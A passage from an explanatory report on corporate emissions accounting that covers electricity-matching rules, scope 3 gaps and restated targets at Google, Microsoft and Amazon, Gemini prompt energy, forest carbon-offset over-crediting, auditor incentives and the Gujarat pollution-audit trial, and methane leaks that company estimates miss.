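Stricter rules could make it harder for a retailer with several hundred shops to help finance a wind farm. No single shop uses enough power to support one, but the chain can sign one long contract for its combined demand, and the developer can borrow against that contract. If a deliverability rule required each shop's certificates to come from its own grid region, the chain might have to split the contract into pieces too small to finance a project. It could then buy cheap certificates instead. Among respondents who opposed deliverability, 75 percent feared this kind of shift.

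Stricter rules could also steer money away from where it would cut the most carbon. Suppose the invented company can pay for a new wind farm that produces 100 gigawatt-hours a year. On a distant grid, the farm would displace coal power that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, avoiding 90,000 tonnes a year. On the company's own grid, it would displace gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, avoiding 40,000 tonnes a year. Under the proposal, only the farm on the company's own grid would lower its scope 2 total. Companies in some countries would also struggle to find enough certificates. Respondents reported that the local supply in Bangladesh fell 65 percent short of consumption.

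Defenders add that nobody can trace electricity through a shared grid over any time interval, so a certificate matched by the hour is still a bookkeeping convention. Jones, of the Center for Resource Solutions, a US non-profit that certifies renewable energy sales, argues that the priority is more demand for clean electricity, since non-emitting sources supply only about 42 percent of US electricity. The GHG Protocol concedes that annual matching can be effective in some contexts and cheaper than hourly matching, and that long-term virtual contracts have helped finance new projects on other grids.

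In a 2024 modelling study described by Princeton Engineering, annual matching did almost nothing to reduce long-term emissions in the United States, and hourly matching was the only strategy tested that consistently reduced them. *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, from the electricity research institute EPRI, also found that round-the-clock matching can cut emissions, but the effect depended on policy incentives, the region and the technology available.

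The defence is convincing for long contracts that get new projects built. It is much weaker for certificates from plants that would have run anyway, but annual matching gives both the same credit.

### Separate statements for separate questions

In July 2026 the standards board asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how company purchases reduce emissions. Hourly matching remains possible but is no longer the only proposal.

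A related GHG Protocol plan may matter more. It would let companies report three separate statements: one for physical emissions from their operations and value chain, one for emissions tied to certificates and similar contracts, and an impact statement for the estimated effect of their actions on emissions elsewhere. The distant wind farm's 90,000 tonnes would go in the impact statement and would not be subtracted from the company's own emissions.

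Avila, He and colleagues, who work at Meta, show in *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (2025) why mixing these quantities would be confusing. They model a data centre that draws 45 megawatts from a small grid with one fossil-fuel generator and one carbon-free generator behind a congested power line. The grid emits 27 tonnes an hour, an average of 0.6 tonnes per megawatt-hour. But each extra megawatt the data centre draws forces the fossil-fuel generator to produce two more and the carbon-free one to produce one less, so the marginal rate is 1.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. At that rate, the data centre's footprint is 81 tonnes an hour, three times what the whole grid emits. The method assigns minus 54 tonnes to the power lines so that the total matches the grid's actual emissions.

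The marginal rate is useful for deciding where to add demand or build a power line, but an inventory entry of 81 tonnes would confuse most readers. ACORE (2026), a US renewable energy industry group, supports an impact method for electricity but says it should not replace the market-based total.

Separate statements could still mislead if companies advertised only the most flattering one. Parsons (2026), in *Lessons for Scope 2 Greenhouse Gas Emissions Accounting*, draws on financial reporting. US companies often publish their own adjusted profit figures, but a securities rule called Regulation G requires them to show the nearest standard figure as well and reconcile the two. Under a similar rule, the invented company could advertise zero emissions only if it also showed 40,000 tonnes and explained the difference.

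Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*, reported in November that SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. The invented company might then have to publish its 60 percent hourly match alongside its claim to be 100 percent renewable. This would give readers the information they need to question the claim, though it wouldn't settle which total is right.

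Where two defensible methods give very different totals, a disclosure rule should require every company to report the total from the same reference method. A company that also reports another total should show it beside the first and explain the difference. Companies should also have to measure progress by the method they used to set their targets.

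## Supply-chain emissions and changed targets at technology companies

A company's scope 3 emissions come from other people's factories, ships and homes, so it has no bill or meter for them. The GHG Protocol divides them into fifteen categories, including purchased goods, capital goods such as buildings and servers, business travel, the use of sold products, and investments. Klaaßen and Stoll noted in *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021) that scope 3 makes up over 80 percent of total emissions in most US and Chinese industries.

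Scope 3 made up 85 percent of the 2025 emissions of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when scope 2 is measured by the market-based method. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, dated June 2026, lists 0.09 million tonnes in scope 1, 2.8 million in market-based scope 2 and 15.9 million in scope 3. With location-based scope 2 emissions of 15.1 million tonnes, scope 3 would be 51 percent of the total, so its share is high partly because of Alphabet's clean-electricity contracts.

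### Estimates from spending

For many purchases, a company estimates the emissions by multiplying what it spent by an average emission factor for the industry. If it spends $10 million on server racks and the factor is 0.3 kilograms per dollar, it records 3,000 tonnes. That figure stays the same if the supplier switches to clean power, but it drops to 2,700 tonnes if the company negotiates a 10 percent discount, although the factory made the same racks in the same way.

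Suppliers' own data would fix this, but they are scarce. Alphabet used data from its suppliers and other partners for about 2 percent of its emissions from purchased goods and services and about 7 percent of those from capital goods, the two categories that make up most of its scope 3 emissions. For much of its data-centre hardware, it uses engineering models of the components, which are more specific than spending averages but still produce estimates. Nearly all the data for transport came from partners.

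Supplier data can also be incomplete. Klaaßen and Stoll report that a CDP programme collected figures from over 5,500 direct suppliers, but only a third of them reported their own scope 3 emissions. A buyer who relied on those figures would miss much of the emissions further up the supply chain.

### What technology companies left out

Klaaßen and Stoll tried to measure the omissions. They took the software and hardware companies on a Forbes list of the world's largest public companies and kept the 56 that had submitted a valid response to CDP's 2019 questionnaire. They then looked for three kinds of gap:

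- Half of the companies gave a lower scope 3 figure in their own reports than they gave CDP.
- Of the 380 figures that the companies reported for individual categories, 15 percent covered less than the GHG Protocol's minimum, for example by counting only some kinds of business travel.
- The companies left 282 categories blank without stating that they had no such emissions. Thirty percent of companies omitted purchased goods and services, and 43 percent omitted the use of their products.

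The researchers filled the last two kinds of gap with the median emission rates of similar companies. The combined total rose from 360 to 751 million tonnes. The median company's total quadrupled, and one company's grew 185-fold. Companies with ambitious climate pledges had smaller gaps, under 20 percent for Microsoft, Google and Apple.

The method raises the total. The researchers kept a company's incomplete figure if it was above the median rate, and they assumed that a blank category mattered unless the company had ruled it out. Technology companies also supply one another, so the sum across 56 companies counts some tonnes more than once. The finding about inconsistent reports doesn't depend on these assumptions. Inconsistent reporting explained 60 percent of the gap among software companies, which means these companies had already calculated most of the missing emissions and disclosed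 them elsewhere.

### Google's two totals

In 2021 Google set a goal of reaching net-zero emissions by 2030, partly by halving its combined scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions from their 2019 level. It chose 2019 as the baseline because the pandemic had made 2020, the latest year with data, unrepresentative.

The trend since then has been hard to follow. In its 2023 report, Google changed its scope 3 method without recalculating earlier years. Google gave no percentage for progress in the accompanying summary because of the change. Its 2024 report put 2023 emissions at 14.3 million tonnes, which Calma, a reporter at The Verge, described as a 48 percent rise since 2019.

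Google's *2025 Environmental Report* highlighted a new "ambition-based" total, which covers only the emissions that count towards the company's target. It leaves out food for staff, some other everyday purchases, and capital goods for Alphabet's smaller businesses. Google considered these peripheral or hard to influence. The excluded emissions made up 25 percent of its 2019 scope 3 emissions, and the Science Based Targets initiative allows companies to exclude up to 33 percent.

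The new headline figure for 2024 was 11.5 million tonnes. Emissions had risen 11 percent on a consistent basis, but comparing the new figure with the previous year's headline would have shown a 20 percent fall. Google did apply the exclusions to every year, including 2019, and it kept the full inventory in its data tables. The Verge's *Google’s carbon emissions went up again as its AI push continues* gave the full 2024 total as 15.2 million tonnes. The last row below shows a comparison that Google did not make, but could have made by leaving the 2019 figure unchanged.

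| What the comparison counts | 2019 (million tonnes) | 2024 (million tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in both years | 9.87 | 15.19 | +54% |
| Target categories, in both years | 7.66 | 11.55 | +51% |
| Everything in 2019, target categories in 2024 | 9.87 | 11.55 | +17% |

The exclusions hardly changed the trend, but they took 24 percent off the 2024 headline.

The ambition-based total in Google's 2026 report was 18 percent higher than a year earlier and 81 percent higher than in 2019, according to the trade publication ESG Dive. It came to about 14.5 million tonnes, against 18.8 million in the full inventory. The gap used to consist only of excluded categories, but Brandt (2026) explains in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google now also subtracts scope 3 reductions from market instruments that the GHG Protocol does not yet recognise, including certificates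 for suppliers' electricity and for sustainable aviation fuel. Readers need separate figures for the exclusions and the subtractions to see how much each contributes to the gap.

Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, attributes the rise to AI infrastructure growing faster than grids are getting cleaner, and to suppliers in Asia-Pacific countries with little carbon-free power. Supply-chain emissions grew 25 percent in 2025, while emissions from Google's own operations fell 2 percent. Brandt says that efficiency and clean energy avoided over 58 million tonnes that year. That figure depends on a scenario in which Google grew just as fast without those measures, so faster growth lets the company claim more avoided emissions.

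### Microsoft gives up some certificates

Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits. Microsoft's *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) still measures progress against 2020. Its *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) called a 23.4 percent rise in emissions since 2020 "modest" compared with 71 percent growth in revenue and 168 percent growth in energy use. Those figures imply that emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 28 percent, but Microsoft's promise was about total emissions.

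Emissions then rose 25 percent in a single year, from 16.21 to 20.29 million tonnes. ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* quotes the company as attributing the rise to more data centres and a pause in buying renewable energy certificates that do not add new power to the grid. Microsoft did not say how much each contributed, but the scope figures give a rough limit. Facilities Dive reported that scope 2 went from 2 to 13 percent of the total, an increase of about 2.3 million tonnes, which is more than half of the overall rise. If scope 2 had stayed level, the total would have risen by about 11 percent.

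Some of the scope 2 increase must come from greater electricity use, so the certificates probably account for less than 2.3 million tonnes. But Microsoft's reported trend got worse partly because it had stopped using the certificates, which are a weak accounting instrument. It could have kept this change from counting against it by also publishing the previous year's total without them.

### Amazon's total and its carbon intensity

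Amazon pledged in 2019 to reach net-zero emissions across its operations by 2040 and repeats that goal in its latest sustainability report. It emitted 80.9 million tonnes in 2025. Transport Topics' *Amazon emissions rose 16% in 2025* (2026) put the increase since 2019 at 58 percent and cited data-centre construction, purchased electricity and delivery fuel. The base year matters a great deal, because the increase from 2021, when Amazon first reported 71.5 million tonnes, is only 13 percent.

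Amazon has often reported its progress as carbon intensity, or emissions per dollar of sales, which falls whenever sales grow faster than emissions. On a web page listing its goals, Amazon put a 13 percent fall in carbon intensity since 2022 beside the net-zero target. Murray reported in *Progress will not be linear* that carbon intensity fell 4 percent in 2024 while total emissions rose 6 percent. In 2025 carbon intensity rose for the first time since 2019, according to GeekWire.

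Amazon says the path to 2040 "won't always be straight", and that may be true. Readers could use a yearly or five-yearly limit on total emissions to judge whether a 16 percent rise this year is on course, but they can't judge that from a goal fifteen years away.

Per-unit figures are useful when customers move work from their own inefficient servers to Amazon's or Google's. The cloud company's total emissions go up even if worldwide emissions go down. Emissions per unit of computing would capture that improvement, but they can't show whether a company is meeting a promise to cut its total.

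### The energy behind one Gemini prompt

In August 2025 Google published *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which estimated that the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and released 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The energy figure covers more than most earlier estimates did. It consists of 0.14 watt-hours for AI chips, 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory that support them, 0.02 for machines on standby and 0.02 for cooling and other overheads. A narrower method that counts only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gave 0.10 watt-hours. The study excludes model training, data storage, external networks and users' devices. Its figure is for text prompts, so it does not cover image or video generation.

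The carbon figure includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware and uses Google's market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour for electricity. At the location-based rate of 345 grams, the figure would be about 0.09 grams per prompt, roughly three times as high.

The researchers calculate each model's average energy per prompt, rank the models by that average, and publish the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. They prefer this median to an overall mean because a few very demanding prompts can distort a mean, which is a fair reason if the aim is to describe a typical user's prompt. But the median can move very differently from total energy use. Suppose an assistant has a small model that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 5. As long as the small model handles more than half the prompts, the median stays at 0.2, even if total energy use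 rises because the large model handles a growing share.

| | Prompts to small model | Prompts to large model | Median (Wh) | Total energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 45 | 55 | 5 | 284 |
| Second year | 110 | 90 | 0.2 | 472 |

The median falls by 96 percent and total energy rises by 66 percent, although neither model has become more efficient.

Elsworth and colleagues report that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold over a year and emissions fell 44-fold. They attribute a 23-fold reduction in energy to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to keeping machines busier. The improvements they list include smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, so a shift like the one in the table may explain part of the fall. They report neither the mean nor the number of prompts, which would show how large that part is. Google cautions that the estimate describes one point in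 time and that no outside party has verified it.

Google's electricity demand grew 37 percent in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). This is consistent with the prompt figure, which covers a small part of what the company does. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 88 gigawatt-hours a year, or 0.2 percent of the electricity that Alphabet's data centres used in 2025. The rest goes to other uses, including search, video, cloud customers, AI training and any prompts that need far more than the median.

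### Recalculating earlier years

The standard remedy for a broken trend is to restate base-year figures, as a company must after buying or selling a large business. The GHG Protocol's 2004 standard also requires restatement when a company significantly changes its method or discovers a significant error. Ordinary growth does not justify a restatement, so a company that builds new data centres has to show the increase in emissions. If the old data no longer exist, the company can estimate them or disclose the break in the series.

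Restatements of past emissions can be easy to miss. Google's 2025 report gave 3.13 million tonnes for its own operations in 2024. The 2025 figure was 2.90 million, which is 7 percent lower, but Google claimed a fall of only 2 percent. This implies that it had since lowered the 2024 figure to about 2.96 million. Halverson (2025) reported Amazon's 2024 total as 68.25 million tonnes. The 2025 total is 19 percent higher, yet Amazon reported a 16 percent rise, so it appears to have raised the 2024 figure. These revisions made both Google's progress and Amazon's emissions growth look smaller. Both may be sound corrections, but readers need the old figure, the new one and the reason for the change to judge them.

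Restating past figures also can't convert progress on an old target into progress on a new one. From 2007 to 2022, Google claimed to be carbon neutral because it bought carbon credits to cover its remaining emissions. It has since replaced that claim with the more demanding 2030 goal.

A disclosure rule should require a company that changes what it counts or how it counts to recalculate earlier years and publish the old and new figures together. The company should report any per-unit figure beside the absolute total, and if it replaces a target, it should keep reporting against the old one until the original deadline.

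## Carbon offsets checked by auditors whom the sellers pay

Google's old claim to be carbon neutral depended on carbon offsets. Each offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project elsewhere has supposedly removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. Companies report these credits separately from their emissions inventories, but subtract them from their emissions when they claim to be neutral. A company can calculate a power station's emissions from its fuel bills, but nobody can directly measure avoided emissions, because they never happened.

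### How a forest produces credits

The biggest dispute concerns projects for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, known as REDD+. A developer finds a threatened forest and predicts how much of it would disappear without protection. The developer typically extrapolates this prediction, called the baseline, from about ten years of clearing in a nearby reference area. The project then pays for patrols, or for farming that needs less land, and satellite images show how much of the forest is actually lost.

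credits = (predicted loss − observed loss) × carbon released per hectare

The developer hires an auditor, who checks the plan at the start and the results later. If the auditor approves, a registry issues the credits and the developer can sell them. The largest voluntary registry is Verra, a US non-profit.

Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares, and it loses 100. The registry credits the project with saving 900 hectares. At 300 tonnes per hectare, and ignoring deductions for risks such as fire, that makes 270,000 credits. If, judging by comparable unprotected forest, only 300 hectares would have been lost without the project, it saved 200 hectares, or 60,000 tonnes. Buyers who used all the credits would have claimed to offset 210,000 tonnes more than the project saved. The count of 100 lost hectares was accurate, so the error came entirely from the predicted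 loss of 1,000.

### Comparing projects with similar forests

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested baselines of this kind in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. For each project site, they looked for unprotected areas with similar features and similar pressure from clearing. They weighted these areas so that their combined deforestation matched the site's before the project began. They then used this combination, called a synthetic control, to estimate what would have happened without the project.

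In the version published in *Science*, only eight of 26 sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines to compare credits. According to Mongabay's *REDD+ projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023), those baselines would have allowed about 89 million credits, but comparison with the controls supported 6.1 percent of them. More than 60 million of the credits would have come from projects with no significant effect on deforestation.

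West and colleagues suggested three reasons for the inflated baselines. Developers may have extended an alarming trend that no longer applied. They also tended to fix a baseline for ten years, even if the local economy changed. Some may have exaggerated on purpose, since a higher baseline means more credits to sell. The rules made this easy by letting developers choose among several approved methods.

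### Replies from Verra and the developers' side

The registry Verra argued in *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023) that a synthetic control is also a guess about something unobservable, and that researchers can pick the settings that give the result they want. It pointed out that some controls were hundreds of kilometres from the project and that two projects had only one control area each. Verra considered a reference area chosen with local knowledge a better guide.

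Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) went further in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, calling for the assessment to be retracted or heavily revised. The team included an employee of Conservation International, an environmental group, and a member of a Verra advisory group. In one of their examples, a rainforest project in Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The project was meant to stop a logging concession on its land, but none of the control areas had one.

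They also objected to the satellite data. If the data detect a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly mark a share *f* of standing forest as cleared, then:

measured saving = true saving × (*d* − *f*)

For dry African forests, they took *d* as 0.19 and *f* as 0.08, so a project that saved 200 hectares would appear to have saved only 22, which is a serious problem for the African results. For wet tropical forest, the values were 0.83 and 0.002, and the same project would appear to have saved about 166 hectares. That shortfall of about 34 hectares is far too small to explain a gap between 200 and 900.

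Mitchard and colleagues also found two errors in West and colleagues' calculations. One was comparing real savings with the number of credits that developers first predicted, but registries had issued fewer. Correcting both errors raised the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 percent. Mitchard and colleagues argued that better data and better controls would raise it much more.

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) later tested that argument in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, which combined six evaluations of 44 projects. They estimated that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, but that the projects together had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supported (95 percent confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects raise that combined ratio, and the average ratio per project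 was 4.1. Three projects had claimed too little.

The researchers checked the complaint about satellites by comparing a public European dataset with the developers' own maps of 36 project areas. The European data showed more deforestation, with a median of 0.26 percent a year against 0.17 percent in the developers' maps. With a different definition of forest loss, the two sources did not differ significantly. Under either definition, the European data did not miss clearing that the developers had found. The researchers could not repeat the test for the reference areas because the developers had not published deforestation rates for them.

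The reference areas explain much of the overstatement. Loggers and farmers clear accessible land first, and across the 17 projects with mapped reference areas, those areas were significantly easier to reach and less forested than the project land. One Peruvian project used a reference area just outside its border that was on average 14 hours' travel from the nearest town, while the project's forest was more than 25 hours away.

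Some in the industry argue that outside researchers miss local threats, such as a land dispute, that also influenced the developer's choice of site. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. In their sample, 23 projects had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, though five had not overclaimed. A hidden factor as influential as accessibility, the strongest one they could measure, would explain the excess claims of only five more projects. If it were three times as influential, six projects would still have claimed too much.

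The Swinfield paper is not wholly independent of the first study, since West is an author of both. But *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from 52 projects in 12 countries. It seems safe to conclude that the first generation of forest projects claimed several times as much credit as they should have, though the exact multiple is uncertain.

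### Stoves, wind farms and waste gas

Forests are only part of the market. For *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) searched the academic literature for studies that compared credited projects with a credible alternative, such as similar households or land outside the scheme. They found 14 studies covering 2,346 projects, which had received 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued. For each type of project, they calculated what share of the credits issued matched reductions supported by the studies, giving larger projects more weight. They estimated that 812 million of the credits did not represent real reductions.

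| Project type | Credits matched by real reductions | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction (a waste gas from making refrigerants) | 68% | Plants made more waste gas when destroying it earned credits |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted too much clearing |
| SF₆ destruction (an industrial waste gas) | 16% | As for HFC-23, but more extreme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Developers overestimated stove use and fuel savings |
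| Wind power in China | 0% | Credited farms looked as profitable as farms built without credits |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% | Owners enrolled land they were already logging less |

The zeros are uncertain because Probst and colleagues counted effects as zero when the underlying studies found them statistically insignificant. But they also left out some risks that would lower the estimates, such as forests burning down after the credits have been sold.

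Estimates for a single project are much less reliable than the averages. Two research teams evaluated the same 26 forest projects, and their results were only moderately correlated, at 0.4. A buyer therefore cannot use either team's results to determine with confidence whether a particular credit is sound.

### What the registries have changed

Verra said its projects had achieved "enormous impact" but accepted that the system needed improvement. It had been revising its forest rules since 2020, and in November 2023 it released a new method that gives developers much less control over the baseline. Independent data providers now estimate expected deforestation for a whole country or region, and Verra allocates a share to each project according to its risk. Verra and another registry, Gold Standard, have also stopped accepting wind farms in most countries, although the newer Global Carbon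 Council still accepts them.

In April 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* described the first generation of forest methods as largely phased out and their successors as badly delayed. The market was worth about a quarter of its 2022 peak of $2 billion. Swinfield and colleagues consider independent baselines essential but not enough, because a neutral forecast can still be wrong. They want registries to issue credits only after comparing a project's forest with similar forests over the same years.

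### The fight over credits at the Science Based Targets initiative

While researchers argued over the quality of credits, companies asked to use more of them. On 9 April 2024 the SBTi's board announced that it would let companies use environmental certificates, including carbon credits, against their scope 3 emissions. Until then, a company with an approved target had to cut those emissions within its own value chain.

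Supporters argued that many companies could not control their suppliers' emissions and would abandon their targets if they had no flexibility. They also argued that credits would send money to forests and poorer countries that needed it immediately. SBTi staff replied in a letter that the board had bypassed the initiative's process and ignored the evidence, and called for the chief executive and the board members behind the decision to resign. Critics also pointed to the influence of the Bezos Earth Fund, which had funded the SBTi and favoured wider use of credits.

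Three days after the announcement, the board said that the standard had not changed and that any change would go through the normal process. In July the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, announced that he was leaving for personal reasons. Later that month the SBTi published a review of evidence submitted by companies and others, which suggested that many types of credit did not deliver the promised reductions.

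Under the first version of the SBTi's net-zero standard, which companies could still use for new targets in 2026, a company cannot count carbon credits as progress towards an emissions target, but it may buy them in addition to making its own cuts. The draft replacement that the SBTi released in November 2025 kept credits separate from emissions cuts and proposed formal recognition for companies that pay for climate action elsewhere.

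The supporters had a point that protecting a forest may be the most useful thing a company can buy. But suppose a company must cut its scope 3 emissions by 250,000 tonnes and buys 250,000 forest credits instead. If the credits were overstated by a factor of 10.7, the company would report meeting its target after avoiding only about 23,000 tonnes. Keeping credits in a separate account lets the company fund the forest without claiming to have met the target.

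### Why the auditors approved these projects

Every project in these studies had passed an audit. In *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in *Science*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that this was to be expected. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays has a financial reason to please the developer, and even an honest auditor is likely to favour the client without noticing. Buyers in most markets would object to an inflated product, but buyers of carbon credits benefit from a cheap and plentiful supply, as do the registries.

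Giles and Coglianese examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had identified as significantly overstated. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports their main result, that 64 percent of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Because Giles and Coglianese chose projects already identified as overstated, the figure does not measure how often auditors fail, but it does make it hard to blame the problem on a few rogue firms.

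Incentives are probably only part of the explanation. Verra's rules also let developers choose among methods and reference areas. An auditor could therefore follow the rules and still approve a baseline of 1,000 hectares, and even a better auditor would have had little power to reject it.

### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers have directly tested whether paying auditors differently makes them more truthful, though with factories instead of forests. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollutants in its air and water. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. For the lower fee, some auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

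Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for 233 plants, chosen at random from 473. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform, which ran through 2009 and 2010, had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant could not refuse.
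- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

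Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many auditors had apparently made up readings slightly below the limit, where they would not attract attention. The table gives the share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

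| Plants | Auditors' readings | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the reformed plants. Their honesty depended on the terms of the job, so the improvement did not come only from recruiting better firms.

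The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely closed or disconnected plants slightly over the limit but usually did so to those more than ten times over, so the worst polluters had the most reason to fear truthful reports. Without a regulator willing to act on them, the same audits might not have reduced pollution.

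Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so their trial does not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, higher fees and repeat checks. The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. This comparison is not randomized, and it assumes that nothing else changed then.

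The researchers expected the trial's reforms to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors win work despite the repeat checks. Without the checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings. The trial lasted two years, and the checkers might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor, as companies also do for assurance of their emissions inventories.

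Offset registries could copy most of the Gujarat scheme by collecting a fee from every developer, assigning the auditors and paying for repeat checks. But the repeat checks worked in Gujarat because a second engineer could sample the same water. A second forester could confirm that 100 hectares of forest had been lost, but could not tell from a visit whether the loss without the project would have been 300 hectares or 1,000.

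A disclosure rule should bar companies from choosing or paying their own auditors, and should require someone else to recheck a random sample of each auditor's work. When a figure depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, a party with no stake in the result should make that estimate and revise it when better evidence arrives.

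## Methane leaks that company estimates miss

Unlike avoided deforestation, a large methane leak is visible to anyone with the right camera, aircraft or satellite. Methane is the main component of natural gas, and it escapes from wells, pipes, tanks and faulty flares. The Durango Herald reports that it traps about 80 times as much heat as carbon dioxide over 20 years. That is nearly three times the 100-year value that inventories typically use. But many oil and gas companies calculate their leaks instead of measuring them, and the calculations are least accurate for the largest leaks.

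### Estimates from equipment counts

The usual estimate starts from a list of equipment:

methane per year = number of components × standard leak factor × hours in use

The leak factor is an emission factor based on earlier measurements of similar equipment. Suppose a company runs 1,000 well sites, each with 500 valves and fittings, and the factor is 2 grams of methane an hour for each valve or fitting. The company estimates that each site leaks 1 kilogram an hour, and reports 8,760 tonnes a year for all its sites.

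Suppose the valves do leak at that rate, but at any given moment ten of the sites are also releasing 100 kilograms an hour each, because a tank hatch has stuck open or a flare has gone out. These releases add 1,000 kilograms an hour, so the true total is 17,520 tonnes a year. About 1 percent of the sites emit half the methane. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values make up much of the total.

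A few spot checks would not fix the estimate. If the company measured 50 sites at random, it would have about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten large releases. If it found one and scaled up, it would assume that 20 sites had large releases and overstate its total by half.

Repairs also don't lower the company's reported total under the formula, which stays at 8,760 tonnes whether the hatch is open for a day or a year.

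### What measurements found

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, used ground-based measurements of whole facilities, which capture every source on a site. They checked the results against aircraft observations over areas that produced about 30 percent of US gas, then scaled up to the whole country. They estimated emissions of 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, plus or minus 2 million, which was 2.3 percent of gross gas production and about 60 percent above the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) national inventory. They thought the inventory probably missed releases during abnormal operating conditions, such as the stuck hatch in the example.

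A larger study, *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024), combined data from 15 aerial campaigns over six US regions, which accounted for 52 percent of onshore oil production and 29 percent of gas production. It used simulations to estimate the emissions that the flights did not measure in each region. On average, about 3 percent of the gas escaped, roughly three times the government's estimate. In the Los Angeles Times' *US energy industry methane emissions are triple what government thinks, study finds* (2024), Sherwin said that roughly 1 percent of sites accounted for about half of the emissions in most cases. The invented company's emissions were similarly concentrated.

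The gap varied by region. Technology Networks' *Methane emissions from US fossil fuel facilities are nearly three times higher* reported that in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado, the team's estimates matched the EPA's or fell below them. So a company can't correct its own figure by multiplying it by three.

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) later found an even larger gap. *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher* compares EDF's measurements with EPA estimates and puts regional losses at under 1 percent to nearly 8 percent of gas production. EDF also organised the field studies behind the 2018 paper, so the two results are not fully independent. The studies covered different places and years, so the larger gap does not show that leaks have grown.

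All three comparisons are with government estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about any one company's report. More direct evidence comes from the industry's reaction to a 2024 revision of the EPA's methane reporting rule, which required companies to count very large releases as well. Resilience's *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026) describes a private trade-group meeting in 2023 where an energy analyst called the planned change a "major PR headache". In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise four- to tenfold, while another consultant told a gas group in 2026 that he or she expected an increase of only about 16 percent. The gas producer EQT has cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025, which shows, as Microsoft's certificates did, that more honest accounting can make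 a company look worse.

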